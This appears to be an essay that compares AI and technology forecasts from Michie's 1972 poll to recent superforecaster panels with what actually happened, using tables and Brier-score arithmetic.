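The differences are typically smaller when forecasters grade their own predictions and publish the details. The annual State of AI Report rates its one-year predictions from 2018 to 2024 as 53% correct if only full hits count, and 59% if partial hits count as half.

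### Muehlhauser's doubts

In 2019, Muehlhauser investigated how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that he could learn very little from the historical record. He thought the studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti all had many of the same weaknesses.

Vague wording was the most obvious one. His examples of precise forecasts are mostly about things somebody was already measuring, such as population, fuel efficiency and employment. The vague ones are mostly about technology, including the 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would qualify, or one that beat people at chess.

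Precise wording doesn't always make a forecast easy to check. One forecaster predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers who checked this for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

He also found that long-range forecasters rarely stated probabilities and that there was seldom a baseline to compare their results with. A hit rate of 80% is poor if educated non-experts would have scored 90% on the same questions. The ideal baseline would be a poll of such people taken when the experts made their forecasts, but hardly anyone thought of doing this in the 1960s.

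Forecasters also had weak incentives to be careful, because nobody was likely to check their answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the researchers nor the funders of the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to see whether the forecasts were right.

Writers who argue about long-range forecasting tend to choose examples that suit them. In 2014, for instance, journalists celebrated the predictions Isaac Asimov had made in 1964 about life 50 years later. Kott and Perconti point out that these assessments were anecdotal and that they knew of no systematic count. Many other people also made predictions in 1964, and the wrong ones don't get the same attention.

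Muehlhauser tried to avoid these problems by commissioning a new study from members of the team behind Fye and colleagues' work. The resulting report, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, covered only forecasts of ten years or more and added subjects such as economics and population. Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too.

Many futurists would reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Hines says forecasts are best used in a range of alternatives that make people think. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly says that a successful forecast need not be accurate. This is a fair defence of scenarios that a company uses to test its plans, but not of a survey that gives a date or a headline that says what experts expect by 2040, because readers will naturally take these as claims about what will happen.

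Kott and Perconti are more optimistic than Muehlhauser and think that long-range forecasts can be accurate enough to guide research spending. Both views could be right, since a laboratory choosing between research projects can benefit from knowing which technologies are likely to be feasible within 25 years, even if the predicted dates are inaccurate. But Muehlhauser's objection about comparisons still applies to their study. We can't tell how much the forecasters' expertise contributed without knowing how many of the 81 forecasts an ordinary Army officer would have got right in the 1990s.

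### Tetlock's political experts

Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had come closest to avoiding these problems. For the project that became his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics for probabilities on carefully worded questions. A typical question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. The answer options covered every outcome and didn't overlap, so he could work out how well someone choosing at random would do.

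Tetlock found that specialists forecast little better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and that simple rules that extended past trends were more accurate than both. He also found that people who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Muehlhauser checked whether this work shows, as people sometimes claim, that experts are no better than chance beyond five years. He found that accuracy did fall towards chance with longer horizons, but by less than he had assumed. The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's book usually covered three to five years, because very few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock's later work with superforecasters mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

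In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues published results from the longer forecasts. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, even over long periods, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help with long-range forecasts, though apparently only on some subjects.

Open Philanthropy has also begun to check its staff's forecasts about grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that longer horizons didn't hurt the forecasts' accuracy. Few if any of the ten-year forecasts could have come due by then, so this is mainly evidence about shorter ones.

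Tetlock's results don't fully apply to technology. Budgets can rise or fall, and a party that wins one election may lose the next. Technical progress is usually harder to reverse, and some of it follows trends that last for decades, which is why forecasts about computing have done well. A panel predicting what computers will be able to do therefore has an advantage that Tetlock's experts lacked.

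That advantage shrinks when the question is what people will do with the technology. These are political and social questions, such as whether governments will regulate AI, companies will cut corners or voters will believe fake videos, and they are much closer to the ones Tetlock asked. Most of the Lancaster forecasts are of this kind, so the track record of Tetlock's experts is probably a better guide to the forecasts' accuracy than Kahn and Wiener's success with computers.

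## What became of the AI forecasts whose dates have passed?

Experts have expected some AI advances too early and others too late. In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. The researchers also expected computers to match the best entrants in a famous university mathematics contest by about 2050, and this happened about 25 years early.

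### Computer scientists in 1972

The oldest known survey about human-level AI is also one of the more cautious. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gives the breakdown of their answers, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

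| Years away | Date | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | By 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 | After 2022 | 42% |

Readers were not told who the respondents were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that the article gives almost no information about how the poll was done, and that Michie may not have run it himself. The respondents also seem to have had only five dates to choose from. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have had to round up to 50.

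When Grace wrote that, almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year date has since passed. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before the end of 2022, and hardly anyone would say that it matched an adult's intelligence in every area. So about 59% of the respondents expected human-level AI too early. The other 42% could still be right, but "more than 50 years" is a very safe answer because it has no upper limit.

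The people who chose 50 years may not have been badly wrong. Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as correct if its error was no more than 30% of its horizon. The 50-year forecast would count as correct under this rule if human-level AI arrived by 2037. The deadline for the 20-year forecast, with the same allowance, passed in 1998.

### Was AI always twenty years away?

Respondents to Michie's survey put human-level AI about fifty years away, further than the thirty to forty years typical of the later surveys that Grace compared with it. Both are longer than the twenty years that, according to a common joke, experts have predicted ever since the field began.

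Some individuals do fit the joke that AI is always 20 years away. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, then 16 years away, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, then 24 years away. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

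Even the famous quotations are less reliable than they seem. Muehlhauser checked the originals and found that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough terrain, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotes. There were also prominent doubters, such as John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who was not persuaded by Minsky's and John McCarthy's optimistic arguments at a panel discussion in 1961.

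Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists covers far more people than the surviving quotations do. The MIRI collection of AI predictions has only eleven others from before 1980. It seems to count the whole poll as a single prediction, so a graph of the collection gives the poll the same weight as one enthusiast's prediction.

The 1972 survey is enough to show that "they always say twenty years" was false of most of those asked, but it doesn't prove that the field's founders were cautious. By then researchers had had sixteen years of disappointments since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, and Grace accepts that many may have been extremely optimistic at the start. One survey with coarse answers can't establish what the typical researcher thought in 1960.

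Michie also reported answers about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nobody attached a date, so these answers can't be scored, but they show that the worry is much older than ChatGPT.

### Jobs in 2025

In the winter of 2013 to 2014, Pew and Elon University asked whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Aaron Smith and Janna Anderson reported the results in *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014). Of nearly 1,900 people who answered an open invitation, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

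The experts were so evenly split that some were bound to be right, and a journalist could have used the same survey to write that experts feared for jobs or that they didn't. Many of the people who answered "no" agreed with the other side that machines would take over a lot of existing work by 2025, but they thought new jobs would make up for it.

At first sight, the 52% seem to have been right. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2014, and unemployment had fallen from about 6% to a little over 4%. Population growth explains part of the increase in jobs, but the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs also rose, from about 77% to above 80%.

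Pew and Elon asked whether machines would destroy more jobs than they created, though, and these figures don't show that. In 2014 the United States was still recovering from a deep recession, so employment could have grown strongly even if machines had caused a net loss of jobs. Measuring their effect would require estimating how many jobs there would have been without the new technology.

They would also have to decide which jobs count as created by a machine. Suppose a warehouse buys robots, dismisses 40 pickers and hires 10 technicians. Deliveries become cheaper, orders rise, and a haulage firm takes on 50 drivers. The result is a net loss of 30 jobs if only the technicians count as new jobs, or a net gain of 20 if the drivers count too.

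Economists disagree even about how older robots affected employment, though they have had years to study the data. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points between 1990 and 2007. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries over a similar period and found no significant effect on total employment.

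The closest thing to support for the 48% came just before the deadline, in 2025, when Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. A relative decline in one age group is compatible with growing employment overall.

So the forecast can't be strictly judged right or wrong. Most people would take the question to be whether machines would leave noticeably fewer jobs by 2025, and on that reading the 52% who said no were right. But an official deciding in 2014 whether to expand retraining would have learned very little from the survey, and would learn only slightly more from checking it now.

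### Scoring the AI researchers' milestones

Large surveys of AI researchers are better for checking forecasts because they cover specific achievements as well as human-level AI. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones in 2016, and AI Impacts repeated many of the questions in 2022 and 2023. The dates below are those by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible, according to the combined answers.

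Several of the achievements have published results behind them:

- Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in the journal Science in 2019 that their program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at six-player poker.
- DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AlphaStar, a player of the strategy game StarCraft II, in 2019, and Agent57, a player of Atari video games, in 2020.
- OpenAI published exam results for its language model GPT-4 in 2023, including the top grade in an American history exam for school students that requires essays.
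- The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper of the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. The best human score that year was 90.

| Milestone | Even odds by | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | People were still beating the programs | Late |
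| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | Pluribus, 2019 | Slightly early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | About 2022 | Robots could fold clothes by 2024, but slowly | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but didn't work from video | Late, on a strict reading |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 (2016 survey), about 2027 (2022), 2025 (2023) | GPT-4, 2023, if not earlier models | Early |
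| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | About 2025 | Agent57, 2020, on the standard set of 57 games | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Driverless freight runs began on a Texas route in 2025 | Open |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Coding agents can do much of this, but there is no agreed test | Open |
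| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | About 25 years early |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the dates come from the 2016 survey. Seven of them have passed or fall in 2026. AI reached four of those milestones on time and missed three. This is about what we should expect from a well-calibrated group, because a milestone should arrive by its 50% date about half the time. Seven milestones are too few to prove good calibration, and a different selection from the 32 could give a better or worse result.

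The researchers' forecasts were too late for tasks that consist of text, code or mathematics, and too early for some that involve handling cloth or reacting to moving pictures. Few people in 2016 expected that one kind of system, trained to predict text, would soon write essays, programs and proofs, and this one surprise explains several of the forecasts that were too late.

The Angry Birds forecast may have been right even though nobody demonstrated the achievement. Respondents predicted what would be feasible, and a feasible achievement still needs somebody to work on it. Laboratories spent heavily on StarCraft and poker, which bring prestige, while the Angry Birds contest attracted mostly small university teams.

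The most embarrassing forecasts were about Python code. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2025 that researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected AI to start writing simple Python code around 2027. Researchers surveyed six years before had given an earlier date, and in 2021 OpenAI had already released a model that wrote short Python functions. Some respondents may have set a high standard for "concise, efficient, human-readable" code. Others probably worked in other areas, such as computer vision, and hadn't tried the new tools.

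People can also change their near-term forecasts without changing their long-term ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when Zhang's team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the group's forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, but its date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift to 2076 was not statistically significant, and few people answered both surveys. Still, the result gives no sign that faster progress on small tasks had made respondents expect high-level machine intelligence sooner.

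### The 10% dates

Most surveys also asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a table the project has since kept up to date, lets readers see which of those years have passed.

| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 2020 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 2020 | 2050 |
| AGI conference, 2012 | 2022 | 2040 |
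| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 2023 | 2048 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2012 | 2025 | 2035 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |

At the end of 2025 no machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people, or even carry out most human professions, so most of these dates passed without the event. This doesn't count against the forecasters, who thought there was a 90% chance that the event wouldn't happen by then. But it is only weak evidence that they forecast well, because the surveys asked about roughly the same event. The six dates that passed without it are closer to one successful forecast than to six.

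The 2009 survey is a partial exception because the figures in the table are for passing the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. If five minutes is long enough, the conference's even-odds date of 2040 was about 15 years too late. But the survey's respondents may have had a longer and tougher test in mind, and most people now regard the Turing test as a poor measure of human-level intelligence.

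### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament with four stages. Participants first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams. They were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

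This design resembles a Delphi study, except that participants could argue with one another directly and the organisers planned from the start to score their forecasts. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions.

Participants had underestimated AI on all four results the institute highlighted. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

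| Result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were closer on every test, though they too thought each result less likely than not. A calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that then happens, but four such surprises in a row seem to have a common cause. Presumably both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve, which made their forecasts too low each time.

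### Working out a score

The Olympiad question shows how a confident mistake affects a Brier score. The calculation is simplest with a yes-or-no version of the question, whether AI would reach gold by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, so the outcome counts as 1.

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84
- Someone who answered 50%: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Both groups scored far worse than a 50% forecast would have. The experts' advantage looks small given that their probability was almost four times as high as the superforecasters'. If no system had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and both would have looked excellent.

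A few good forecasts can offset one bad miss. A forecaster who gave 2.3% to the Olympiad result, which happened, and to three other events that didn't would average 0.24 over the four questions, slightly better than a coin toss. A respectable overall score can therefore hide a serious weakness in one subject. But one miss is not enough reason to dismiss superforecasters, because if they are well calibrated, about one in every 43 events they consider 2.3% likely will happen.

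### Where the superforecasters' caution paid off

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

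In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Someone who had seen only the AI questions would have concluded that subject knowledge beats forecasting skill, the opposite of what the climate questions suggested. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups were not statistically significant.

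Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two very simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

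The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. This supports reporting a panel's median instead of quoting the member with the most striking forecast. For AI, though, the median was still wrong, because taking the median can't remove an error that most of the panel shares.

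### Early results from the institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much younger, and few of its forecasts have reached their dates. AI progress has already nearly overtaken one of them. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

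| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts' median. The forecasts were for the longest time horizon by the end of the year, so the final figure can't be lower than this unless METR revises its measurements.

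The deadline hasn't passed, so it's too early to score the experts, and their forecast may turn out to be close. If another model gets well past 3.4 hours by December, the forecast will have been too low, even though the panellists made it less than nine months ahead and knew the current value at the time.

The experts' answers to the survey's other time-horizon question suggest that they expect progress to slow sharply. Their median forecasts have the time horizon more than doubling in the last eight months of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, but not reaching 8 hours until 2030. The second increase is only slightly larger proportionally, but it would take more than three years. The two medians may come from different people, and some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

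A forecast with precise wording and a firm date can also become hard to score if the tasks used to measure models stop being hard enough. METR said in May 2026 that, with its current set of tasks, its measurements of the length of tasks that a model completes half the time were unreliable above 16 hours.

ForecastBench, which updates every night, ranks AI systems and people by how well they forecast events. In early 2026, the institute asked its panel when AI would overtake superforecasters on it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

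By July the institute was claiming that AI had matched superforecasters. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) accepted that one AI system and the superforecasters' median were the two closest to the top, but calculated that neither had clearly beaten the market prices supplied with some of the questions. A system that copied those prices would do about as well, so whether AI now forecasts as well as the best people depends partly on whether copying a good forecast counts as forecasting.

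### From test scores to effects on society

Most of the forecasts that can be scored are about what AI systems can do. Futurists mostly predict how those abilities will affect people, and a good or bad record of forecasting AI test scores is only weak evidence of how accurate those predictions are.

The timing of AI's social effects depends partly on its abilities. AI can't replace translators before it can translate, so a forecaster who is ten years wrong about an ability will probably misjudge when its effects begin. The researchers and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to take early dates for some social effects more seriously than they did in 2022.

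Mistakes about ability and adoption can cancel out. Suppose someone in 2015 predicted that law firms would rely on AI to write contracts by 2040, because they expected AI to write them competently by 2035 and firms to take another five years to rely on it. If the ability arrived in 2025 and firms took fifteen years, the prediction would come true even though both estimates were wrong.

Radiology is the best-known example of AI gaining an ability without the expected effect on jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2025 AI was good at detecting many abnormalities on scans, but the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists also talk to patients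 and other doctors, and somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers found a similar gap between AI tools' test scores and their real effects, though later tools seem to have narrowed it within about a year.

The persuasion tournament offers more direct evidence. The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If skill at short-range questions carried over to big questions about society, the most accurate participants might have agreed with each other about the long-term risks, but they didn't. A reader therefore can't use the scores so far to decide whether the worried participants or the relaxed ones are more likely to be right.

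That result is also limited because only 38 questions had been resolved and most participants were about equally accurate, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The institute can check again in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. Those questions include the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American economic output that comes from software and information services. Statistical offices already measure these effects on society, so it will be clear what the forecasters meant, though people may well disagree about how much of the change was due to AI.

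A survey can also connect abilities with effects by asking for a separate date for each. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, ran a Delphi study in which AI experts gave one date for the prototype of a future product and another for its commercial version. With both dates, a reader can check whether the experts misjudged the research or the market. If Hinton had given separate dates for software that reads scans well and for hospitals that employ fewer radiologists, he could have been roughly right about the first and wrong about the second.

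The institute has also asked its panel about AI's total effect. In 2025 and 2026, panellists estimated where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which is on a par with the rise of humans.

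Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The superforecasters had started lower, and their larger rise is what one might expect from people who had recently been too cautious about AI. Unlike the Lancaster futurists' forecasts, these have both probabilities and a date. But judging them in 2040 will still require deciding whether AI's importance has been closer to that of electricity or agriculture, and historians could disagree about that for decades.
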